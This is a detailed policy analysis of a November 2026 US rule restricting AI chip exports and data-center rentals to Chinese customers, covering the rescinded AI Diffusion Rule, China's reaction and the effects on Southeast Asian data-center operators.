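Malaysian companies complain about both cost and uncertainty. On the day the rule took effect, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that industry leaders and economists wanted clearer guidance and help from the government. Ten days earlier, Powers (2026) had warned in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which made compliance harder.

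An operator with a few large tenants should be able to afford the checks. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, a lease of 758 H100s brings in about $13 million a year, far more than it costs to investigate one company's owners. The burden is heavier for a cloud provider with hundreds of small customers, which may have to check them all to know its total. For chip designers, BIS estimated in April that 20 additional approvals would involve 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. The estimate excludes the cost of delaying a product while BIS considers the application.

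The objection about ambiguity is stronger, because companies do not know how far "robust" checks must go or how large a Chinese shareholding has to be before it suggests control. BIS was somewhat more specific in January 2026, when it allowed H200 sales to China and required buyers to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

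BIS could reply that a fixed ownership percentage would show Chinese investors how much they could hold without attracting attention. But it accepted the case for clear tests in January 2025, when it adopted tests based on manufacturing technology and transistor count after foundries and others asked for more detailed guidance. It could publish a minimum set of ownership checks and still require companies to investigate red flags. An operator that had done those checks would then know its legal position if a tenant deceived it.

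Tenants may not want their names or cluster sizes passed to a server distributor that also supplies their competitors. Foundries have a similar problem keeping customers' designs confidential. BIS partly solved this in 2025 by choosing measures that a manufacturer can check without reading the design file, but the November change makes those measures useless for designers in the listed countries.

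Data centers can avoid much of the problem, because checking who owns a tenant does not require access to its data or code. An operator could also certify to its supplier, without naming covered customers, that together they use less than the threshold. If their total is higher, the operator can give the names to BIS in a confidential license application. But a supplier with reason to doubt the certificate would still have to ask for more information.

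## The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office, and BIS never enforced it, so formally rescinding it in November 2026 had little immediate effect on most exporters. But BIS kept two parts of the old rule, and the new license requirements would be much less effective without them.

### What the rule would have done

The earlier chip controls were mainly meant to keep chips away from China. The AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to influence which countries companies built their largest AI data centers in. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology".

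The rule required a license to send the more powerful AI chips to any country, then softened the requirement for most of them. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, treats three groups of countries differently:

- **Eighteen allies**, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries or the United States could receive unlimited chips there without a license, once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them.
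- **Macau and the arms-embargoed countries**, including China. BIS would presume denial.
- **All other countries**, from India and Brazil to Poland and Switzerland. BIS would presume approval until a country had received 790,000,000 TPP of chips between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and then refuse further licenses. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its limit doubled.

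A buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could get up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips did not count toward the country's limit. The White House expected most orders to qualify for this exemption, especially those from universities and hospitals.

The limits were low for countries with large data-center industries. Megaspeed's recorded imports of 136,000 chips would have been more than double Malaysia's limit if all the chips were as powerful as H100s and arrived after 2024.

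#### Approved data-center operators

Large operators could avoid the country limits by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted in advance. American and allied companies could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Companies with this status had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia, for example. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

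Companies from any country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. Each company's limit was to rise from 633,000,000 TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

In return, operators had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security, build server areas without windows, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. They also had to send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year and end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips. National operators had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

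A buyer of Megaspeed's size would probably have needed national status. BIS would then have had a customer list and regular inventories before Nvidia had to search for 50,000 chips. The rule might not have prevented smuggling, but it would have given BIS an earlier chance to notice it.

#### Closed model weights

The rule also created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the category initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. 16,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed would take about six months to perform that many operations.

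Sending such weights abroad required a license, and BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered outside the United States and the allied countries. American and allied companies could store weights without a license in secure facilities outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The control excluded open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

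The limits on renting out chips depended on the same category. Approved operators could not rent out chips to companies from outside the United States and the allied countries for training a 4E091 model. Recipients using the exemption for allied countries had to promise to follow the same limit. But operators could rent out chips for running models, and under the rule's text this would change only if similar limits applied inside the United States. A Chinese developer might also have argued that it could rent chips for training because it intended to publish the weights. BIS could have replied that a model still in training is not yet published.

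### Unenforced but still in the regulations

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but some license exceptions were available immediately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Technology companies and several US allies objected to the rule. On May 13, the bureau announced that it intended to rescind it, and Kessler told staff not to enforce it in the meantime (Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

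The announcement did not remove anything from the regulations. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the government's online edition still included the license exception for allied countries and its certificate requirement. Under that text, an exporter shipping chips to France still needed the certificate, although BIS had said it would not ask for it.

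Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on May 12, GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

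Commerce had argued that it was only announcing how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO answered that an agency may decide which violations to pursue first, but that Commerce had set aside the whole rule for everyone. Commerce had also said that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made the decision hard to present as an internal matter.

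GAO cannot order BIS to enforce a rule, so its decision did not change what exporters did. But the decision confirmed that companies shipping without the required licenses were relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule. In principle, a later administration could have tried to penalize them, though a court would probably have been reluctant to allow that.

It was also unclear whether companies could still use the rule's exemptions if BIS was treating the whole rule as no longer in effect. For example, a chip packager in Vietnam, for which BIS had required licenses since 2023, might have wanted to use the new exception for manufacturers. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" over parts of the rule that repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. The most consequential example was the dispute over Chinese-owned subsidiaries, which BIS addressed on May 31, 2026.

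### Two drafts of a replacement

In May 2025, BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. By July, the Commerce Department had drafted a rule that would have restricted AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). Under the draft, companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for a few months. Other exemptions would have protected the chip-packaging trade.

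The draft did not settle what security conditions should apply to American chips in foreign data centers. Lutnick had told Congress in June that allies could buy AI chips if an "approved American data centre operator" ran them. Like the November 2026 rule, the draft paired the rescission with new controls on Southeast Asia, but BIS did not issue it.

A second draft, "AI Action Plan Implementation", went to other agencies for review in late February 2026. It was much broader and would have required US approval for exports of AI chips anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a quick review. For orders of 200,000 or more, foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

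When news of the draft appeared, Commerce denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* argued that parts of the new plan would be more burdensome than the old rule, because the plan also covered the 18 allies and called for investment in the United States, which the old rule had never required.

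The comparison is less one-sided when measured by computing power instead of number of chips. A thousand GB300s have about 60 million TPP, more than twice the amount that the old rule exempted for small buyers. But buyers needed no license under the old exemption, while the draft only provided for a faster decision.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. A former official told Reuters that this probably reflected disagreements within the administration over how to combine AI supremacy with national security. Three days later, another part of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program to promote American AI technology abroad, which an analysis from Fudan University treats as a separate initiative. Commerce did not rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until November, when it introduced targeted controls but no new worldwide system.

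### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, so the country limits no longer had a purpose. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule also removes category 4E091 and several license exceptions. An American developer therefore no longer needs a license under 4E091 to send closed model weights to a data center abroad, though other controls, such as those on weapons-related uses, could still apply.

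BIS kept two pieces of the AI Diffusion Rule, a license exception for manufacturers and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items.

**License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)** lets private companies receive AI chips to develop, produce or temporarily store them before shipment to the final user. The January 2025 text excludes companies that a foreign government controls, and those that are located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. It generally requires that the finished products go to customers outside those places.

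The ACM exception matters more now that BIS requires licenses for Malaysia. Without it, a manufacturer could need a license to send chips to a packaging plant in Penang even if the chips were bound for a data center in Texas. The exception does not allow a data center to use the chips.

A warehouse full of finished AI chips creates some risk of diversion because it is an obvious target for smugglers. The text requires companies to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and to update their records at least every six months, but a dishonest company could move many chips between updates.

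The worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule supports both the new country requirement and the data-center control. Under the narrower scope that applied before 2025, a shipment from Taiwan to a Singaporean-owned data center in Singapore might have fallen outside the EAR, and the license requirement for Singapore would have been easy to avoid.

### How the two designs compare

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
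|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license? | Anyone sending the more powerful AI chips abroad, unless an exception or approved status applies | Anyone sending AI chips to listed countries or, above the threshold, knowingly supplying a data center with Chinese or other covered customers |
| Which countries? | All, with 18 allies largely exempt and numerical limits for most others | The five countries and the groups from 2023; the data-center control applies anywhere abroad |
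| How are US companies treated? | Exempt in allied countries; elsewhere, approved operators must keep most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries | Exempt from the five-country requirement if monthly reports are filed; the data-center control still applies |
| Is remote access covered? | Training controlled closed models, but not running models | Both training and running models, above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
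| Are model weights controlled? | Yes, for the most advanced closed models | No |

The new rule is therefore much looser for some buyers and stricter for others. Under the Diffusion Rule, an Indian cloud company that wanted 60,000 H100s would have needed approved status or a higher limit for India. It now needs no license, as long as it does not rent too many of them to covered customers. A Brazilian hospital that wanted eight H100s would have been exempt as a small buyer, but its supplier now needs a license.

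The treatment of Chinese customers also changed. Under the old rule, a German operator could have rented 2,000 H100s to a Beijing company to run a chatbot. The operator's supplier now needs a license if it knows about the rental.

### Whether the new rule restores part of the old one

A critic could call the November 2026 rule a partial return of the AI Diffusion Rule. The five countries were all in the old rule's middle group, and their buyers again need licenses while American companies get better treatment. BIS also kept the legal reach that made worldwide licensing possible. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, so the department could gradually bring back licensing for much of the middle group without writing another large regulation.

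The administration can fairly answer that this part of the rule only restores BIS's 2023 requirements, which covered more than 40 countries, and adds five more countries.

The two rules also have different purposes. The Biden administration wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries, so it limited how much computing power even trusted American companies could place elsewhere. Under the new rule, an American company could put most of its chips in Malaysia as long as it met the reporting requirements and did not supply too much computing power to covered customers. The new data-center control covers running models, which the old rule expressly allowed, so it does not restore any part of that rule.

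The critic is therefore right about the five countries and the foreign direct product rule, but wrong about the design as a whole. Even in the five countries, the old rule was in some ways better for local buyers. Under it, BIS presumed approval up to a published limit and set up a public dashboard showing how much of each country's limit remained. Case-by-case review has no fixed limit, so BIS could approve more chips than the old rule allowed, or far fewer. A Malaysian operator has no comparable way to tell in advance how many it will approve.

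## China's response and the Shenzhen summit

China protested the November 2026 rule on November 17, the day before President Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet President Xi Jinping. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A week later, however, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It could have restored the ban by letting the suspension expire.

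### The statements of November 17

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said, "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson named no measure and set no deadline, and the wording leaves Beijing to decide when Washington has "insisted". Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, read the statement more narrowly, as meaning that China would retaliate if the United States went ahead with the rule, which it did two days later. The spokesperson also called for the two sides to resolve their differences through consultation.

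Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both ministries said that the United States had stretched the idea of national security too far, interfered in normal trade between China and other countries, and departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

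### The complaint and the American answer

In American law, long-arm jurisdiction is a court's power over a defendant outside its territory who has some connection to it. Chinese officials use the phrase more broadly, for American rules that bind foreigners abroad. The data-center requirement is a clear example. If a Malaysian operator rents Taiwanese-made chips to a company in Beijing, neither company is American and the rental takes place outside the United States, but Washington claims authority over the chips because they were made with American technology.

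Countries generally accept that a state may regulate its own territory and citizens. They disagree about whether it may also regulate a product after it has left the country. China objects to such controls, as others have. In 1982 the European Community protested when the Reagan administration applied American export controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

However, China has adopted the same principle. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares these to long-standing US controls on semiconductors. Beijing has suspended its controls but not repealed them, so it is poorly placed to object to the principle.

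Economic coercion usually means threatening a country's trade to make it change its policies. A license requirement for American-designed chips is a weak example, since no country has to sell its technology to everyone. The term better fits BIS's warning that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that "tolerate evasion", because the United States is using access to its market to influence how Malaysia or Thailand treats leases that are legal there.

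China has another fair point about unequal treatment. Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). An operator in Johor may therefore lose a customer that its competitor in Virginia can keep.

BIS said in its press release that the rule would stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. This is a reasonable reply to the charge about national security, because an engineer in Shanghai can train much the same model on a rented chip in Johor as on a local one. But it does not answer the charge about jurisdiction. The word "circumvented" also suggests that renting was improper, although BIS had treated it as outside its regulations since 2009. China could fairly call such leases normal trade until November 19, but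 the United States was not obliged to keep allowing them.

### The trade truce and its deadlines

The presidents' agreement that both ministries meant was presumably the trade truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in late 2025, after a year of rising tariffs and export bans. The two countries lowered tariffs and suspended several of their newest restrictions for a year.

Stan, again citing Bloomberg, describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. The November rule looks like a breach of that bargain. American officials, who were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, could answer that China had fallen short first. Because the terms were never written down, it is hard to say who broke them.

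The truce was due to expire in November 2026. When Xi visited the White House in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to extend it by two months. He also said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Each government then had to extend its own suspensions, and both did.

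| Suspended measure | Suspension was due to end | Date of extension | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on affiliates of listed companies | November 9, 2026 | November 9 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and battery materials | November 10, 2026 | November 9 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's export ban on 16 US entities | About November 10, 2026 | November 9 | About January 10, 2027 |
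| China's trade and investment ban on 11 US entities | About November 10, 2026 | November 9 | About January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | November 27, 2026 | November 24 | January 27, 2027 |

#### The American suspension

BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. The rule automatically extends the restrictions on listed companies to any firm that one or more of them together own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). For example, the restrictions would apply to a firm if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent.

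The affiliates rule would have returned automatically on November 10, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed this to January, renewing the US side of the truce. BIS filed the document at 4:15 p.m. on November 5. Less than an hour later, according to Axios, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips, a step Lutnick thought could start a trade war.

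The suspension also limits BIS's November 23 listing of Megaspeed on the Entity List, which covers the seven companies that BIS named but does not automatically cover other companies that those seven own.

#### The Chinese suspensions

China extended most of its suspensions on November 9, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and two reports from the state news agency. The rule appeared about a week later, so the extensions are not evidence of how Beijing reacted to it. The commerce ministry attributed the relief for listed American entities to an earlier round of trade talks.

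That relief is also limited, because Beijing has replaced the bans with license requirements and can still refuse individual sales. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) notes that Chinese exporters still have to apply to the ministry before selling dual-use goods to the 16 entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes a similar approval process for doing business with the other 11.

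The decision of November 24 is much better evidence of Beijing's reaction. The rule had been in force for five days, and BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ministry nevertheless extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials until January 27. A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in place. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

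The two-month extension was the same length as the one both governments had agreed on in September, before the rule existed, so it was not necessarily a warning, even though the original suspension had lasted a year. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) also thought that the new date roughly matched the end of the truce.

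### What Trump and Xi said about chips

Trump attended the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two presidents held their formal talks on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Bessent and Marco Rubio, whose staffs BIS had credited with writing the rule, sat beside Trump, according to *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026).

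The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention chips or export controls. Xi asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, and those concerns could include chips or export controls. On AI, he spoke only about guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

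Trump's remarks are the main source for the American side of the conversation. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI at dinner on November 18, but did not say whether they had discussed chips. When answering about Jensen Huang, he contradicted himself, first saying "We did not discuss it" and then that he might have mentioned it "just briefly" (AsiaOne's *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026)).

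A reporter asked Trump at a press conference on November 20 whether he was considering easing the chip restrictions after meeting Xi. Trump answered, "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China." He later said, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go" (AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026)).

These accounts differ in emphasis but do not necessarily conflict. The Chinese text covers the formal meeting, while Trump's remarks about AI concerned the dinner. Beijing may also have left chips out to keep the public account friendly. Trump's two answers on November 20 are harder to reconcile. The first suggests that chip restrictions could be part of a deal, and the second suggests that the best chips could not.

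Neither answer clearly applies to renting. Trump spoke of selling older chips to China, but § 744.24 also restricts renting older chips abroad, including the H100 from 2022. An administration that applied his distinction between older and newer chips to rentals might approve leases of H100s and refuse leases of Blackwell chips.

The summit did not visibly soften the rule. BIS published it on November 19 as planned, Trump announced no change to it, and the Chinese account contained none. Trump and Xi's meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin that day produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress was easier to make on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

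The rule could still become part of the negotiations. BIS reviews data-center applications case by case, so Washington could ease the restrictions by granting more licenses without amending the rule. Because licensing information is generally confidential, outsiders might not notice. Existing data centers also have until February 17 to get their licenses, more than a month after the truce is due to end.

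### Beijing's options

Minerals are China's strongest means of retaliation. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift. Besides the controls it has suspended, it has required export licenses since April 2025 for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Chinese officials decide on each application separately, so they could slow deliveries without an announcement. American officials were already complaining about slow deliveries before the rule, so a late shipment in December would not by itself be evidence of retaliation.

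Beijing could also act against American companies by bringing back the bans on the 27 listed entities or adding new names. Companies on its "unreliable entity list" may not trade with China or make new investments there. This would visibly target particular firms and would probably do less general damage than a minerals ban.

Limits on buying Nvidia's chips would cost the company little at present, because China is buying few of them. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips were still not being delivered. Grunewald's estimate that about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November suggests that deliveries began in the autumn, unless one of the accounts is wrong. A purchasing ban would also hurt Chinese developers, just as the rule makes it harder for them to rent chips abroad.

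Beijing was supporting domestic chipmakers such as Huawei long before the rule, which gives it another reason to increase that support. Trump made a similar point on November 20, when he said that if Americans did not sell China chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves". However, new factories take years to build.

### Whether the trade war has come

Lutnick's warning had not come true by early December, at least in Beijing's publicly announced measures. The best test was the minerals ban, a powerful measure that would have returned automatically four days after the ministry's decision. China chose to keep it suspended. Quieter retaliation, such as delayed licenses or private advice to Chinese buyers, is harder to rule out.

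Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offered one explanation for this restraint. She told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blamed the new restrictions on divisions inside the US administration, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. If she is right, retaliating would have risked alienating Trump, whom they considered the American most likely to help.

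China may also be holding back its strongest measures until December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that Beijing expected Democrats to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress takes office in January. The American affiliates rule and China's wider rare-earth controls will return after January 10 unless the two governments extend the suspensions again, and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony could follow 17 days later.

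## Effects on data-center operators, chip makers and Chinese AI developers

On November 17, the day China's ministries protested, investors in Kuala Lumpur sold shares in companies that build, power or run data centers. The other changes measured by early December were a 7 percent fall in the rental price of one of Nvidia's best chips and some extra caution among lenders. The larger claims about the rule are forecasts, including one that the time between Moonshot's major models will double.

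### The sell-off in Malaysia

The steepest reported share price falls were at two engineering contractors, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, according to The Edge Malaysia, cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Contractors depend more on new projects than on data centers already running. Shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on AI data centers, fell about half as far. Latiff and Kok (2026), in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*, also reported smaller falls at Singaporean companies that supply the chip industry.

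| Company | Business | Fall during trading on November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Holdings (Malaysia) | Engineering for data centers and similar sites | Up to 19.51% |
| MN Holdings (Malaysia) | Power cables and substations | Up to 19.35% |
| YTL Power (Malaysia) | Electricity and AI data centers | Nearly 10% |
| YTL Corp (Malaysia) | Parent of YTL Power | 8% |
| Frontken (Malaysia) | Services for the chip industry | 4% |
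| Frencken (Singapore) | Supplier to the chip-equipment maker ASML | 3.91% |
| AEM (Singapore) | Chip testing | 2.9% |

Five data-center stocks fell far enough to trigger a suspension of intraday short selling (betting that a price will fall and settling the bet the same day). The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026) called the selling a "knee-jerk reaction". The figures for MN Holdings and Critical Holdings are the day's lowest prices rather than closing prices, so they show how alarmed investors were that day but not whether the shares recovered.

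Jensen Huang's resignation is unlikely to be the main cause of the sharp falls in Kuala Lumpur. He resigned on Thursday, November 12, so investors there could have reacted on Friday or Monday, but the sharp falls came on Tuesday, with the news of the rule. The scandal may have made investors more nervous, since Latiff and Kok write that the region's companies were already expecting closer scrutiny.

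*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. YTL's shareholders therefore had reason to worry about Megaspeed as well as the rule.

### How much Malaysia depends on Chinese demand

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-center and cloud investment across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026. This was 35.2 percent of all the investment the country approved in that period, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Approvals record what companies intend to spend, so some of this money may never arrive. A slowdown would also hurt builders, because data-center projects helped Malaysia's construction sector grow 6 percent in the third quarter.

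Nobody publishes figures on how much of this capacity serves Chinese companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32 percent of the capacity operating in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. For Malaysia and Thailand, the estimate is more than 45 percent.

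The share that the data-center control threatens must be smaller, because the estimate covers all kinds of data centers, including those that store videos or run online shops and may contain few advanced chips. Mustaffa's industry sources make the same point about Malaysia, where many sites host social media and e-commerce. In the other data centers, some of the AI chips run recommender systems, which BIS exempts.

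#### Lenders and owners

Losing a tenant would hurt Southeast Asian operators more than it would hurt the large American cloud companies. Companies built 16 percent of Southeast Asia's operating capacity for their own use, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The rest of Southeast Asia's capacity belongs to landlords, who mostly borrowed from banks to build it and need rent to repay the loans.

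Banks have lent $48 billion to data centers in the region since 2023 through syndicated loans, which are shared by several banks. Southeast Asian banks provided 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. Garcia Herrero found only $3.6 billion in loans from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects that get more than 80 percent of their revenue from China-linked sources, but warned that the data are scarce.

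A single loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in the region, is much larger. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of it, or 64 percent, which implies a total of about $30 billion. These banks probably face less risk than those lending to ByteDance's landlords, because ByteDance can repay them with income from its other business.

Banks have begun asking clients who uses their chips and demanding proof that they comply with the new rules. The Malaysian bank Maybank is reviewing its portfolio. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective", and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. The industry was already facing questions about its financing and returns before the rule, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

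Garcia Herrero considers Bridge and DayOne the most exposed owners. They hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and their ties to China come mainly through ByteDance. American private equity firms own four of the ten and are considering selling all four. The sales will be harder if buyers have doubts about the tenants.

#### Whether half of the planned capacity will disappear

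In the most pessimistic forecast, an unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a data-center project in Malaysia told Mustaffa that up to half the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

Operators signed contracts for large amounts of electricity before they had customers, he said, and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. They wanted to lock in the price, and expected the profit from future demand to outweigh any penalty for leaving the electricity unused. The forecast is therefore less dramatic than it appears, because some of that capacity was not firmly planned and operators might have dropped part of it even without the rule.

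Malaysia's 117 approved data centers have a combined maximum power demand of 23,500 megawatts. If much of that demand was expected to come from Chinese customers, planned construction could shrink considerably without any existing site closing.

### A small fall in rental prices

Rental prices are more direct evidence than share prices, because they show what operators can charge. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up, tracks prices at more than 200 data-center companies. By its index, renting Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). For an operator with 1,000 B300s rented around the clock, that drop would reduce annual revenue of roughly $68 million by about $4.6 million.

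The rule can explain only part of the fall in prices. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said prices were already falling in October, before BIS announced anything. They were still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, when an hour cost $4.55.

Jain says operators in Asia who had counted on Tencent and other Chinese customers now have spare capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US". He would not name the sellers or buyers, and he has a commercial interest in the story because his company is building an exchange for trading computing capacity. His account is plausible, though, because a developer in California can rent chips in Johor over a network just as one in Beijing can, and the chips used to train a model do not need to be near its future users.

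Other evidence suggests that the chips are still scarce. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Rents can fall while chips are scarce if some Asian operators have idle chips and buyers elsewhere are waiting for new ones. In that case, operators should be able to replace their Chinese tenants, though perhaps at lower rents and after some months without tenants. Operators whose chips have not arrived yet are worse off, because in the five countries they need a license before they have anything to rent out.

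### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

**Singapore** has more at stake in trade than in data centers. Its government said in 2025 that companies with operations in Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's sales, but that only 1 percent of sales were physically delivered there. The license requirement for Singapore therefore affects few chips directly. The government is exploring what it calls "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, which could mean easier licensing.

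**Thailand** had 42 data-center projects in February, with 3,400 megawatts of computing load and about $22.6 billion of investment. Most of this load was presumably still under development, since the country's operating capacity is only a few hundred megawatts. Such projects can be very exposed to the rule. In September, for example, the cloud company GMI Cloud was seeking to borrow $300 million for chips that Tencent would use at a Thai site, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia partner GMI Cloud seeks US$300 million loan to buy chips* (2026). Even at $100,000 each, the loan would buy 3,000 chips. If they were Blackwell Ultra chips, this would be 15 times the number a data center can supply to Chinese companies without a license.

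**Indonesia's** data-center market was worth $2.81 billion in 2025. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that Indosat reportedly bought for the Shanghai developer INF Tech would have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million if they were as fast as the B200, nearly seven times the threshold. In that case, Indosat would need a license to keep serving INF Tech after February 17.

Brazil has not been an important place for Chinese AI developers to rent chips. The rule mainly burdens Brazilian buyers, though it could also discourage Chinese companies from bringing new projects there.

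### Whether American cloud companies gain

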